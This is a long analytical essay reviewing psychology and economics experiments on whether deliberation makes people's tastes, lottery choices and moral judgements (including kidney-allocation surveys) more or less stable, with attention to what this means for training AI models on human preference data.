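In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 students rate strawberry jams that trained experts had already rated. Half first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the rest wrote about why they chose their university major. According to The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, the correlation with the experts' ratings was 0.11 for students who had explained their tastes and 0.55 for those who had not.

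In a second study, 243 students chose between college courses. Some analysed their reasons, and others had to evaluate every attribute of every course. Both groups agreed less with expert opinion than a control group did. Evaluating every attribute also made the courses seem more alike. In a reward model that uses the Bradley-Terry formula, a smaller gap between two options' scores means a less predictable choice.

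Agreement with experts is a poor test of whether reasoning brings people closer to what they like, because a student who likes the jam that experts ranked last isn't making a mistake. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, used the participants' own judgments instead. Forty-three women at the University of Virginia looked at five posters: a Monet, a Van Gogh and three humorous ones, mostly of cats. Half described why they liked or disliked each poster, and the others answered questions about their studies. All then rated the posters and picked one to take home, with nobody watching.

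In the control group, 20 of 21 women took an art poster, compared with 14 of the 22 who had given reasons. Both groups liked their chosen posters about equally that day. About 25 days later, an experimenter phoned to ask whether they still had the poster, whether they had hung it up and how much they liked it. The women who had given reasons were less satisfied, by about half a point on a standardised scale.

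Wilson and colleagues think that people explain why they like something with whatever reasons are easiest to put into words, and these may have little to do with the actual cause. Someone choosing a poster may be drawn to a Monet painting of a haystack and struggle to say why, but can easily say that haystacks are dull. People then adopt the opinion their reasons support and choose accordingly. Once the poster is on the wall, they stop listing reasons and go back to their usual way of judging pictures.

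The written reasons fit this account. Women who gave reasons listed about twice as many things they liked about the humorous posters as things they disliked, although the control group did not much care for those posters. The opinion implied by a woman's reasons also correlated with her ratings at 0.93 on average. Giving reasons raised the average rating of the humorous posters from 3.6 to 6.1 on a nine-point scale among women who had taken few art courses, and from 4.2 to 5.0 among women with more training. The study was too small to establish that the effect differed between the two groups.

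The last step, the return of the original taste, is an inference, because nobody rated all five posters again. Among women who took an art poster, those who had given reasons were also less satisfied than the control group. This fits the inference badly, because they had made the choice that most people made without reasoning and so should have had nothing to regret. The comparison is shaky, since it groups women by the poster they chose, but giving reasons may have lowered satisfaction in some other way, perhaps because people remembered the faults they had listed.

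One weakness of the jam study is that most students tasted all five jams before writing any reasons, so they had to rely on memory. Five students in an early version wrote their reasons straight after tasting each jam, and they agreed more closely with the experts. Five people are too few to settle the matter, but poor memory may partly explain why the other students who gave reasons agreed less with the experts.

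Wilson and colleagues don't claim that introspection is harmful in general. Attending to a feeling without explaining it doesn't seem to disturb it, and people can probably say accurately why they like a can opener. They also allow that longer analysis might work better, although in another of their studies, people who analysed their reasons four times changed their attitudes about as much as people who did so once.

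If their explanation is right, the danger is smaller when the features that matter to the choice are already named. A survey describes a kidney patient in a table of named features, so a person who explains the choice leaves out little of what the survey showed. A rater comparing two short stories is closer to the women with the posters, because it is easier to say that one story is longer than to say why the other is funnier.

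### Rating the same thing twice

Levine, Halberstadt and Goldstone (1996), in *Reasoning and the weighting of attributes in attitude judgments*, examined how reasoning affects the weight people give to different features. In one study, people rated 64 cartoon faces that varied in six ways, such as whether the nose was straight or crooked. In another, they rated 60 photographs from a college yearbook. Half the participants thought about their reasons before each rating. The researchers used the ratings to estimate how much each feature counted for each person, and found that people who reasoned weighted the features less consistently. A crooked nose might count heavily against one face and hardly matter in the next. But this kind of analysis would also make someone with steady tastes look inconsistent if they liked a crooked nose only on a round face.

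Weights can shift without changing the final answer, so *The Devil Is in the Deliberation* (Nordgren and Dijksterhuis, 2009) tested the answers themselves. Students rated a set of objects twice, 40 to 50 minutes apart. In most of the experiments, the experimenters asked one group to think hard and find clear reasons before each rating, and another to go with a first impression. They told each group that new research had shown its method to be more accurate.

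Participants rated each object by marking a line without numbers, and the researchers scored the marks on a 50-point scale. *Inconsistency* was the average distance between a person's two marks for the same object.

| Objects rated | People in experiment | Inconsistency after deliberating | Inconsistency with first impressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese ideograms | 32 | 7.9 | 5.8 |
| Paintings | 73 | 3.8 | 3.1 |
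| Jellybean flavours | 60 | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| Apartments with nine features | 90 | 6.6 | 5.2 |
| Apartments with three features | the same 90 | 4.5 | 4.9 |

The jellybean experiment had a third group with no instructions about how to decide, and its average was 3.4. So deliberating seems to have made people less consistent, rather than relying on first impressions making them unusually consistent. Half the paintings belonged to the Museum of Modern Art in New York and half to the Museum of Bad Art in Boston, and people who deliberated were no better at telling which were which.

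In a fifth experiment, 93 people deliberated about ideograms in different ways. Inconsistency averaged 5.6 for those who judged by symmetry alone, 6.8 for those who could deliberate as they liked, and 7.3 for those who considered five features. The groups took about equally long, so the number of features seems to matter independently of the time spent. But people who judged by symmetry alone may just have been answering an easier question. Nordgren and Dijksterhuis make a similar point that someone who rates apartments by counting the electrical sockets in the kitchen will give consistent but poor ratings, as long as they count correctly.

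These results suggest that more considerations make a verdict less steady, the opposite of what happens in the averaging model described earlier. That would make sense if people add features up and the weight they give each one changes between sessions. If the weights change independently and by similar amounts, the total for *n* features varies √*n* times as much as a single feature does, so nine features would give √3, or about 1.7, times the inconsistency of three. The ratio was about 1.5 among people who deliberated about apartments. It was close to 1 among people who used first impressions, as if they had taken in an overall impression and ignored most of the details. This comparison is rough because the nine-feature apartments also took longer to present and were harder to remember.

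The deliberation in these experiments was very short. People who deliberated spent 4.6 seconds on each ideogram in the first session, compared with 2.4 seconds for the others, and the gap for apartments was under a second. Nobody reasoned for nearly as long as it takes to work through the case of the relic at Notre-Dame. A couple of extra seconds may be enough to make people doubt a first impression but not enough to form a better one. A few more seconds helped in the survey experiment with time limits, but those people had questions to read, while these students only had to look or taste.

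The statistics are also fragile. In each experiment, the main comparison is close to the usual 5% threshold for significance, and the one for paintings just misses significance when recalculated from the published test statistic. The claim that deliberation does more harm with complex apartments than with simple ones has a p-value of 0.06. If each of the five experiments had a 50% to 60% chance of success, all five would succeed only 3% to 8% of the time. Their success may be luck, but we would also expect this pattern if some unsuccessful experiments went unpublished. The measure is also limited because a person who uses more of the line after deliberating will move their marks further, even if they rank everything in the same order both times.

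*In Search of Homo Economicus* (Lee, Amir and Ariely, 2009) reports five experiments in which people chose between pairs of products. People who relied more on their emotional reactions made more consistent choices, meaning choices that fit a single ranking. For example, it would be inconsistent to prefer a pen to a mug, the mug to a lamp and the lamp to the pen. Consistency in this sense doesn't show that preferences are stable over time, because a person's ranking could change from one week to the next.

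### Whether distraction beats deliberation

Dijksterhuis and Nordgren had earlier theorized that the unconscious mind handles complicated choices better than conscious thought. In the usual experiment, people see dozens of facts, one at a time, about four imaginary cars, and then spend a few minutes either thinking about the cars or solving puzzles. The MIT Press Reader describes an early study in which 60% of those who solved puzzles chose the best car, compared with 25% of those who thought about the cars, the same rate as guessing.

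This design is weak because each person makes only one choice. If half of all people would pick the best car however they decided, and each group had 30 people, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 25 percentage points about one time in twenty. Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues (2015), in *On making the right choice*, describe a review of 17 early experiments. Only five had found a significant advantage for distraction, and those five had the smallest samples and the largest effects. Calvillo and Penaloza (2009), in *Are complex decisions better left to the unconscious?*, also failed to reproduce the advantage.

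Supporters replied that distraction helps only under certain conditions. Nieuwenstein and colleagues therefore tested 399 students under the conditions that supporters had recommended. Each student made one choice after thinking and another after three minutes of a word-search puzzle. The best car or apartment had nine desirable features out of twelve, and the worst had three. Some students had to deliberate for three minutes, while others could stop when they were ready, because earlier work suggested that people need only about 30 seconds and may do worse if they have to continue. The researchers found no advantage for distraction. When they combined their results with earlier ones, the positive findings came only from small studies.

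This weakens the evidence that deliberation makes ratings less consistent, because that evidence comes from the same research programme and from samples of a similar size. It doesn't refute the finding, since choosing the best car is a different task from giving the same rating twice. We would need a large replication of the ideogram or apartment experiment to know whether the finding holds.

In the car experiments, researchers often decided which car was best by counting every desirable feature equally, so cupholders mattered as much as fuel economy. Some also asked participants how important each feature was, and most participants had chosen the car that their own ratings predicted, whether they had deliberated, been distracted or answered at once. This is encouraging for Armstrong's plan to collect the pieces of a preference and combine them outside the person's head, at least for choices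 as simple as these.

### Letting people correct their own choices

Economists rely on *axioms*, rules about how one choice should relate to another. One of the most disputed is *independence*. Suppose someone prefers a sure $20 to an 80% chance of $30. They then choose between a 25% chance of $20 and a 20% chance of $30. The second pair is the first pair with the same step added to both options, a 75% chance of getting nothing. Because the added step is the same, independence requires someone who preferred the sure $20 to choose the 25% chance of $20, but many people choose the 20% chance of $30.

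In *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), Nielsen and Rehbeck tested whether people who break axioms, or rules for making decisions, think they have made a mistake. Participants first read several axioms and selected the ones they wanted their decisions to satisfy, with money at stake. They then made choices between lotteries that could conflict with those axioms. The experimenters pointed out any conflicts, and participants could change their lottery choices, give up the axiom or leave both unchanged.

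Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered participants six control rules that reversed the axioms, to check that people weren't just agreeing with everything. On average, participants selected about five of the six axioms and fewer than one of the six controls, according to figures in the online appendix. Sixty percent selected all six axioms, but about a third of these people also selected at least one control, which means they endorsed both a rule and its opposite.

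Many participants then revised their lottery choices to fit the axioms they had selected. Nielsen and Rehbeck concluded in their 2019 working paper that most violations in their sample were mistakes. In a shorter online experiment, mistakes were related to response times and measures of cognitive ability.

*Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2012), by Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene, tested how time to think affects moral judgments. People read about adult siblings who had safe, consensual sex, along with either a strong or a weak argument that this was acceptable. Those who had to wait two minutes before judging were swayed more by the strong argument than by the weak one. The strength of the argument mattered much less to those who judged at once. This suggests that time to think helps people respond to the quality of an argument. But being persuaded once doesn't show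 that a person's opinion is stable, and a single scenario about incest is weak evidence for a general claim about moral reasoning.

### When the calculation is the hard part

Some answers may be unstable mainly because people find it hard to work out which option serves their values. In *Cognitive Uncertainty* (2023), the economists Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber asked people how much a lottery was worth to them, then how certain they were that its true worth to them was close to that figure. *Cognitive uncertainty* is a person's doubt about which decision is best by their own standards. It differs from doubt about the world, since a person can know the odds exactly and still not know what the lottery is worth to them.

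People who reported more doubt gave valuations that varied less with the odds. They priced unlikely wins higher and likely wins lower than more certain people did. When the researchers made the description of the odds more complicated, people became less certain and their valuations moved further towards the middle.

A simple formula shows how this could mislead a developer. Suppose a person's answer is a mixture of their considered value and a default they fall back on when unsure:

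answer = λ × considered value + (1 − λ) × default.

If a person cares only about the average payout, a 10% chance of $20 is worth $2 to them and a 90% chance is worth $18. Suppose they find the question so hard that λ is 0.5, and their default is $10. Their answers will then be $6 and $14, halfway between the true values and the default. They might give the same two answers every week, so repeating the questions would not reveal the problem. Fitting a model to these answers would wrongly suggest that the person likes long shots and dislikes likely wins, when the difficulty of the calculation caused both errors.

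Asking people how certain they are takes one extra question and could help a developer decide which answers to trust less. But it will miss some errors. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study, philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion were no less affected by order and wording than those who didn't.

Ryan Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, compared how people value lotteries with how they value riskless payments that require the same calculation. In his lotteries, a person receives the contents of one box drawn at random from 100. In the riskless version, which he calls a *deterministic mirror*, the person receives the average of all 100 boxes. If ten boxes contain $25 each and the rest are empty, the mirror is worth exactly $2.50. Participants overvalued mirrors with few full boxes and undervalued mirrors with many, much as they did with the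 matching lotteries. Attitudes to risk can't explain why people misvalue a certain payment, so Oprea argued that much of what economists had taken for such attitudes comes from the difficulty of valuing the options.

Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn and two colleagues disputed this in a 2025 comment. They pointed out that most participants had made errors on questions testing their understanding of the instructions. Participants who had made no such errors priced the mirrors close to their true value but still showed the familiar pattern for lotteries. On this reading, many participants had mistaken the mirrors for lotteries, and the attitudes to risk are real.

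The comment is a serious problem for the strong claim that attitudes to risk are mostly errors in calculation, but less so for the weaker claim that complexity distorts some people's answers. People who misread instructions may also be the ones who find the arithmetic hard, so excluding them removes some of the evidence for the effect of complexity along with the confusion. AI developers can't exclude such people as easily, because a rater who has misunderstood a long question will usually submit an answer that looks like any other.

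### Why the results point in different directions

It makes sense that reasoning would help more with judging lotteries than with judging posters. A lottery has odds and prizes, so a careful person can notice when two questions about it are equivalent. Reasoning has nothing similar to check in a taste for posters. The women at the University of Virginia could list more reasons, but no list would show that they had been wrong to like the Monet. However, none of these studies gave the same instructions to people judging both.

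Most moral questions involve both steps that can be checked and steps that are more like tastes. In the relic example, Armstrong treats a 10% chance of ten deaths as similar to one certain death. Anyone can check that arithmetic, and a person who thought the expected number of deaths was ten would probably be glad of the correction. How much a medieval relic matters is more like a taste. Thinking for longer could therefore make one step more stable and another less so, and the effect on the verdict would depend on which step decided it.

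The experiments also asked for different kinds of reasoning. Wilson and colleagues asked people to write their reasons in a blank space, which favours whatever is easy to say. Nielsen and Rehbeck showed people two of their own decisions that conflicted with a rule they had chosen, and asked what they wanted to change. This task is narrower, and people can do it without explaining where a feeling came from. In Rawls's reflective equilibrium, people likewise revise their views because their principles and judgements conflict, rather than because they were asked for reasons.

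Part of the disagreement is only about what "consistent" means. Someone who chooses the sure $20 and the 25% chance of $20 this week, then the $30 option in both pairs next week, has obeyed independence both times but changed every answer. Nordgren and Dijksterhuis would count that person as inconsistent, but Nielsen and Rehbeck would not. The experiments on revision therefore give little evidence about whether people give the same answers when asked again later, which developers would need to know before relying on a reasoned answer for months.

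An experiment could separate these explanations by asking people to choose between posters and between lotteries, then to make the same choices a month later. One group would write reasons for their choices, another would be shown conflicts among their own answers, and a third would do neither. Posters can produce conflicts too, for example when someone prefers the Monet to the cat, the cat to the balloon and the balloon to the Monet. If the subject matter explains the earlier results, both kinds of reasoning should make the lottery choices more stable but not the poster choices. If the form of reasoning explains them, showing people their conflicts should make both sets of choices more stable.

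### Following a rule or finding a preference

People who revise their choices to obey an axiom may be discovering what they wanted all along, or they may be deferring to a rule an economist has shown them. *The Effect of Framing on when Choices are Mistakes*, which builds on Nielsen and Rehbeck's design, classifies people as having made a mistake if they revise their lottery choices to comply with an axiom. But people also change their answers when they feel the experimenter expects it. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) observes that the main experimental approaches all involve some education or "preaching", and raises the possibility that some people break the axioms on purpose.

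People who switch between the two pairs could have a good reason. Someone who gives up a sure $20 to gamble and loses may blame themselves, while someone who loses on a 20% chance would probably have lost anyway and has less to regret. If avoiding that regret matters to them, switching is sensible, and following the independence axiom would mean ignoring something they care about. In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave students arguments on both sides, and most of those who had violated independence stood by their choices.

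Deferring to a rule can be a way of expressing one's values. Armstrong would call the wish for one's choices to fit together a meta-preference, and he would count it among a person's values. But it matters whether people still want the rule once they see what it requires of them. Nielsen and Rehbeck's design partly tests this, because participants could give up the axiom after seeing that their choices conflicted with it. However, they had just selected the axiom themselves, so dropping it may have felt like admitting to carelessness.

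Even a sincere revision may be weak evidence of the person's underlying preference. Someone who took the sure $20 and then the 20% chance of $30 can obey independence by changing either choice. Switching the first means taking more risk, and switching the second means taking less. The revised answers would be just as consistent if the person had tossed a coin to pick which choice to change as if they had thought hard about risk, so a developer who saw only those answers could not tell which had happened.

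The direction of the change is more informative. Researchers could show people a similar conflict some weeks later, with different sums of money and no mention of the axiom, and see whether they resolve it the same way. If people pick at random each time, and are equally likely to change either choice, only about half will resolve both conflicts the same way. If nearly everyone does, the revisions reflect something lasting. The first session might still have created it, since people who defended planted answers to a political questionnaire held on to them for at least a week. To find out, the researchers would need a second group who first saw the conflict in the later session. If the first session had taught people to resolve it one way, the second group would resolve it differently.

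## Surveys that repeat the question or compare it with a real choice

Most laboratory experiments end the same day, so they can't show whether people will give the same answer next month or act on it. Political scientists studied the stability of answers by surveying the same people repeatedly over several years. Philip Converse (1964), in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, analysed interviews with Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin.

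Answers from 1956 predicted answers from 1960 about as well as answers from 1958 did, which would be unlikely if opinions had drifted slowly. Converse concluded that a minority held firm opinions, while most of the others had "non-attitudes" and answered more or less at random. Like the 68% agreement discussed earlier, his figure of 13 in 20 has more than one possible explanation. Perhaps 30% of people had firm opinions and the rest picked either answer with equal chance, or perhaps everyone had an opinion and expressed it correctly 77% of the time. Christopher Achen defended something like the second explanation in 1975, attributing much of the instability to vague questions.

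### Moral dilemmas a week apart

People seem to expect moral judgements to be more stable than choices about food. They would want a reason from a friend who condemned capital punishment on Monday and accepted it on Tuesday. To test how stable moral judgements are, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave people six dilemmas in which someone could sacrifice one person to save five. Participants answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not", with "neither" in the middle. About a week later they judged the same six cases again, with the characters renamed to make the cases harder to recognise.

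The researchers recruited 461 people and analysed answers from the 288 who returned and passed the attention checks. On average, 14% of answers crossed the midpoint of the scale, from 8% for a dilemma about a transplant to 20% for one about gas. Another 11% moved onto or off the midpoint. The reversals averaged 3.6 points, so most were not small shifts across the midpoint. Just over half the participants reversed at least one of their six answers.

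A third round, with 241 of the same people, tested whether they had changed their minds for a reason. A reasoned change should last, but people who reversed an answer between the first two rounds had about five times the odds of reversing it again between the second and third. Only 16% said that thinking about or discussing the dilemmas had changed their mind on any of them, and these people made about a fifth of the reversals. People who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking were no more likely to change their answers.

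This looks more like wavering than reflection. People who find a dilemma nearly balanced will tend to switch every week, which would explain why the same people kept switching. A few of the changes could still be lasting, and people may not remember what changed their mind.

The results also allow a rough test of whether working through a scenario makes people's judgements less stable. If it does, judgements about dilemmas should be less stable than agreement with short moral statements. For the dilemmas, the average correlation between the first two rounds was 0.66. A well-known questionnaire of general moral statements produced correlations from 0.68 to 0.82 in one earlier study and from 0.46 to 0.75 in another. Each of those scores averages several statements, which cancels out some noise and makes the correlations higher than they would be for single statements. *On the Stability of Moral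 Judgment Over Time* (Rehren) compared dilemmas directly with the items of two moral questionnaires and found similar stability on three measures. This is mild evidence that longer questions don't make judgements less stable, though a general statement can also take some working out.

### The same kidney patients, ten times

Boerstler and colleagues repeated questions to each person more often. Each person had up to ten sessions of 60 pairs of patients over two weeks. The same six pairs appeared once per session in the first study and twice per session in the second. Patients in the first study had four features: decades of life gained, child dependents, past drinking and past serious crimes. Those in the second had the same five features as the pair described at the start.

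Many participants dropped out. The first study recruited 30 people and analysed 19, and the second recruited 82 and analysed 52. Participants had to answer at least 300 of the 600 questions to be included, and only 29 people in the second study answered all of them. People who finish ten sessions of a repetitive survey are probably more careful than average, so the results may overstate how reliable the public's answers are.

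In the second study, the researchers chose three pairs because they expected nearly everyone to agree, and three because they expected people to disagree.

| Features that differed | Chose the more popular patient | Average response stability |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| 4 | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| 3 | 99.5% | 99.4% |
| 5 | 63.2% | 85.8% |
| 5 | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| 5 | 71.9% | 87.9% |

Participants split almost evenly on the fifth pair, but each of them usually chose the same patient when asked again. Random answers would also have split almost evenly, but response stability would have been about 60%. The disagreement is therefore largely between people who prefer different patients, and the answers are not mostly non-attitudes.

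Participants varied a good deal around the 86% average. On the fourth pair, just over a third chose the same patient every time, while about one in six picked their usual patient less than 70% of the time, which is not far from chance. Given this variation, two answers from the same person would match a little under 80% of the time. Only five of the 52 participants never changed their answer on any of the six pairs.

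Neither accidental selections nor haste explains this instability. After each choice, a window showed which patient was about to receive the kidney and let participants go back, which they did less than 2% of the time. Answers that took nine seconds or more were no more stable than the rest.

Boerstler and colleagues also used the pairs that did not repeat. They trained a separate model on each session's answers, then had each model predict a choice for all 5.76 million possible pairs of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of pairs, compared with 73% for models of two different people, which seems to suggest that people agree with themselves only slightly more than with strangers.

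Much of the shortfall comes from the method. Sixty answers are too few to determine a person's policy, and even models trained on an imaginary participant who followed one rule perfectly agreed on only 89% of pairs. Boerstler and colleagues take the remaining gap, between 89% and 80%, as evidence that people changed how they decided. But the gap combines changes of policy with ordinary noise, because the 89% baseline doesn't allow for mistakes. A real person with a fixed policy who answered a little erratically would produce models that disagreed more often.

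### More people and more trade-offs

Keswani and colleagues ran a larger version, with eight features per patient and up to five sessions about two days apart. Of the 1,410 people who took part, only 132 finished all five sessions. The results come from the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three.

The researchers graded the six repeated pairs by how much the features pulled against each other. In two pairs, the plan was for seven features to favour one patient and one to favour the other. In two more, two features favoured each patient and the rest were equal. In the last two, four features favoured each patient. (By the values in the appendix, one of the supposedly lopsided pairs splits six to two and one of the balanced pairs five to three.)

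In one of the pairs with four differences, one patient is obese and has no children or convictions. The other is of normal weight, has three dependents and two convictions for serious violent crimes, and had one alcoholic drink a day. They have waited equally long and would gain equally from the transplant. Someone who cares about both children and crime has to decide how many convictions it takes to outweigh being a parent, and few people will have thought about that before.

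On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Answers to the lopsided pairs were the most stable. Each person saw a pair six to ten times, so answering by coin toss would have produced departures about 34% to 38% of the time. Answers to even the least stable pair were therefore far from random.

As in the smaller study, the number of features on which two patients differed was a poor predictor of stability, since the patients in the most stable pairs differed in all eight.

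The design nearly separates length from balance, because some evenly divided pairs have four differences and others have eight. If weighing more features made people's answers less stable, their answers should have been less stable on the pairs with eight. The published test covers all six pairs at once, so it doesn't isolate this comparison. With only two pairs of each kind, an odd combination of features in one pair could also determine the result.

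### Difficulty, features and time

Keswani and colleagues used three measures together to predict how stable each person's responses were on each repeated pair. All three had a statistically significant link to lower stability.

The first measure was difficulty, which again meant how close the two patients' fitted scores were. Stability was about four percentage points higher for each additional point between the scores. The second was how widely a person spread their attention across features, which is zero if one feature decides everything and rises as more features count. Stability was about 16 percentage points lower with four equally important features than with one. The third was response time. Stability was about eight percentage points lower at a person's slowest time than at their fastest.

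The link with the number of features may mean that complicated reasoning is unstable, but erratic answers could also explain part of it. If someone answers erratically, a model fitted to their choices will pick up accidental patterns in many features, making it look as if the person uses them all.

The effect of response time is also uncertain because participants chose how long to take. The analysis assumes that stability rises in a straight line as the gap grows, but the Bradley-Terry model predicts a curve that is steep for close choices and nearly flat for easy ones. If slow answers cluster among the closest choices, the analysis may attribute to response time an effect of difficulty that the straight line missed.

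### Four kinds of participant

A person can keep giving the same answers to six repeated pairs while their answers to the other pairs change character, so Keswani and colleagues also measured *model stability*. They trained a model on each session, compared the predictions of two sessions' models on 10,000 random pairs, and corrected for chance:

model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

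If two models agree on 85% of pairs and chance would produce 50%, model stability is 0.7. Stability fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (a correlation of −0.12), which hints at real change, because pure noise would lower stability as much after two days as after eight. In Converse's interviews, which were years apart, stability did not fall as the gap grew.

The researchers then split participants at the median on each measure, which produced four groups.

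| Answers to repeated pairs | Session models | People | Use of features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied on few at the start and fewer later |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Started with more, then relied on fewer |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Relied on many throughout |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Relied on the most and kept changing their importance |

These labels are relative, because splitting at the median means half the participants are labeled unstable however steady they are. The two measures are also correlated (0.65), since erratic answers worsen a participant's score on both.

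People in the last group answered faster than those in the third group, whose answers changed but whose models stayed stable. The last group may have been less attentive, or may have judged each case separately without trying to be consistent. People in the third group seem more likely to have a settled but complicated way of deciding, which leaves them with many close calls. Both groups look unstable on the repeated pairs, but a developer could reasonably use the third group's answers and ask the last group to start again.

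### What instability does to a trained model

Keswani and colleagues trained a small neural network on each person's answers and tested it on other answers from the same person. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people unstable on both measures than for people stable on both. They also fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, on everyone's answers together. This reduced the gap to five points, but GPT-2 did worse than the individual models for all four groups, so the smaller gap doesn't mean that pooling made unstable people's answers easier to predict.

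A higher error rate doesn't prove that a model has learned the wrong values, because the answers used to test it are noisy, as are those used to train it. If a person gives their usual answer 80% of the time, a model that has learned their preferences perfectly will still mispredict 20% of their answers.

When the researchers trained a model on one session and tested it on later ones, its errors for the most unstable group generally grew with the number of questions since training. Steady noise would have made the model equally inaccurate in every later session, so something about these people's choices was changing. The errors don't show whether people had reached better-considered views or become bored.

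### Fatigue or a settled preference

The same doubt applies to the two groups with stable answers, who came to rely more on the feature that mattered most to them. They may have been getting tired or working out what they thought.

Ordinary tiredness seems unlikely to have carried over between sessions, which took about 22 minutes each and were almost two days apart. Boredom with the whole task is more plausible, because it could build up across sessions.

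People who finished all five sessions then rated how much each feature had influenced them. In the two groups with stable answers, these ratings differed more from the fitted models than in the other groups, apparently because people said that several features mattered while their choices depended on very few. Someone who had concluded that only one feature mattered would presumably say so. This favours boredom as the explanation, but only slightly, because the difference was borderline and did not appear when people ranked the features or described their strategy in words.

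Other research offers some support for the idea that preferences settle. *Fallible but improvable* (2026) examined pairs of morally equivalent cases that people often judge differently. Participants could reconsider the cases separately, side by side, or side by side after a prompt to check their consistency. According to the paper's subtitle, repeated evaluation reduced inconsistency. But people can become more consistent either by thinking the cases through or by adopting a crude rule, and the kidney participants may have done either.

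Inviting participants back after a month's rest would help distinguish the explanations. Those who had been bored should use more features again, at least in the first few questions, while those who had worked out what they cared about should still use fewer. The repeated pairs could also help, because each appeared twice per session. Lapses of attention should produce about as many mismatched answers within a session as between sessions, but real changes of mind should produce them mostly between sessions.

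### What people said about the hard pairs

Keswani and colleagues' interviews suggest how the same person could reach different answers without changing their values. Of the 20 interviewees, 14 chose patient A in one of the two contested pairs they discussed, and 12 chose patient A in the other.

Some participants gave a feature more weight when the patients were otherwise similar. One said that waiting time counted for more in the second of two pairs because the patients in it differed less in dependents and years of life. That is a sensible way to decide, but it doesn't fit a model that gives each feature one fixed weight. Using such a model may make it look as if a person changed their policy when only the pair of patients changed.

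Others simplified hard choices by ignoring small differences or counting points, as in the examples at the start, and some then used their most important feature to break a tie. What counts as a small difference can be vague. Suppose a person normally ignores a two-year difference in waiting time and finds the other features tied. If one afternoon the difference seems large enough to count, their answer changes, even though they still care about the same things. Most participants thought assigning weights to features described their approach well, but they could say only which features mattered more, not by how much.

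Missing information is another likely source of instability. Six of the 20 were unsure of some of their judgements, and several said they would need to know more about the patients. One imagined a patient with a child and reasoned that ten more years could mean leaving behind a young adult instead of a child. The description gave only the number of dependents. If the same participant had pictured a grown-up dependent the following week, the argument would not have applied. When an answer takes more steps of reasoning, people have more missing details to fill in, and they may fill them in differently each time.

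These explanations come from single interviews, so they show how people could change their answers but not how often they do. Interviewing the same people twice about the same pair would help show which reasoning step changed when their verdict did.

### Repeated questions in economics

People also change their answers to questions that aren't about morality, even when the answers have consequences. John Hey and Chris Orme (1994), in *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, had 80 people choose between the same 100 pairs of lotteries twice, a few days apart, with real money at stake. About a quarter of the answers changed. Other experiments with repeated lottery choices have found similar rates.

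Economists also use surveys to value things that aren't sold, such as an unspoilt view. In a *choice experiment*, people choose between options that differ in several features, including the cost to their household, and the analyst works out how much money each feature is worth to them. The kidney surveys used a similar format, but without a price. In *Test–Retest Reliability of Choice Experiments in Environmental Valuation*, Ulf Liebe, Jürgen Meyerhoff and Volkmar Hartje (2012) gave the same Germans a choice experiment about wind farms twice, eleven months apart, and found only moderate reliability.

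Economists can tolerate a fair amount of this switching when the goal is to set policy. If one person switches towards the wind farm and another switches away, the average valuation stays the same. But averaging across people doesn't help a developer who wants to model one person's values.

### Saying you would pay

A stable answer may still poorly predict what someone would do. *Hypothetical bias* is the difference between what people say they would do in an imagined case and what they do when the choice is real. Economists usually measure it by asking some people what they would pay for something and collecting actual payments from others. They then divide the average stated amount by the average payment, so a ratio of one means no bias.

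John List and Craig Gallet (2001), in *What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?*, combined 29 studies and found that people overstated their valuations about threefold on average when the choice was hypothetical. James Murphy and colleagues (2005), in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, used 28 studies that had measured hypothetical and actual values in the same way. The median ratio of hypothetical to actual value was only 1.35, but a few very large ratios raised the mean to 2.6. So the bias is common but often modest, and averages across studies exaggerate its size in a typical survey.

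Repeating the question won't reveal this bias, because people may give the same inflated figure each time. A model could still learn the right trade-offs between goods if every answer were too high by the same proportion, but the bias seems to be larger for public goods, such as cleaner rivers, than for things people buy for themselves. Suppose someone would really pay $10 for a bottle of wine and $10 towards a cleaner river, but says $12 and $30. A model trained on the stated amounts would learn that the cleaner river is worth two and a half times as much to them as the wine.

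Asking for choices instead of prices may not make hypothetical answers more accurate. Jonas Schmidt and Tammo Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately Measuring Willingness to Pay for Consumer Goods*, found that hypothetical answers overstated real valuations by 21% on average, and that the bias was larger when researchers inferred prices from choices than when they asked for them directly. This weakens the case for comparisons suggested by the anchoring experiments. Comparisons may keep an irrelevant number from changing a ranking, but they don't make people weigh a price as they would if they had to pay it.

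### Would people do what they said?

*Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn et al., 2018) compared students' answers to hypothetical moral dilemmas with a choice presented as real. The students first rated ten dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. One to two weeks later, 192 of them came to a laboratory and saw an electroshock machine wired to two cages, one with five mice and the other with one. An experimenter told each student that the five mice would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse instead. No shock was delivered, but the students learned this only afterwards.

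Another 83 students read a description of the same situation and said what they would do. According to *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, they were twice as likely to leave the single mouse alone as the students who faced the cages. The ratings of the ten earlier dilemmas did not predict who pressed the real button, but they did predict some of what students later reported about their doubt and discomfort over the decision.

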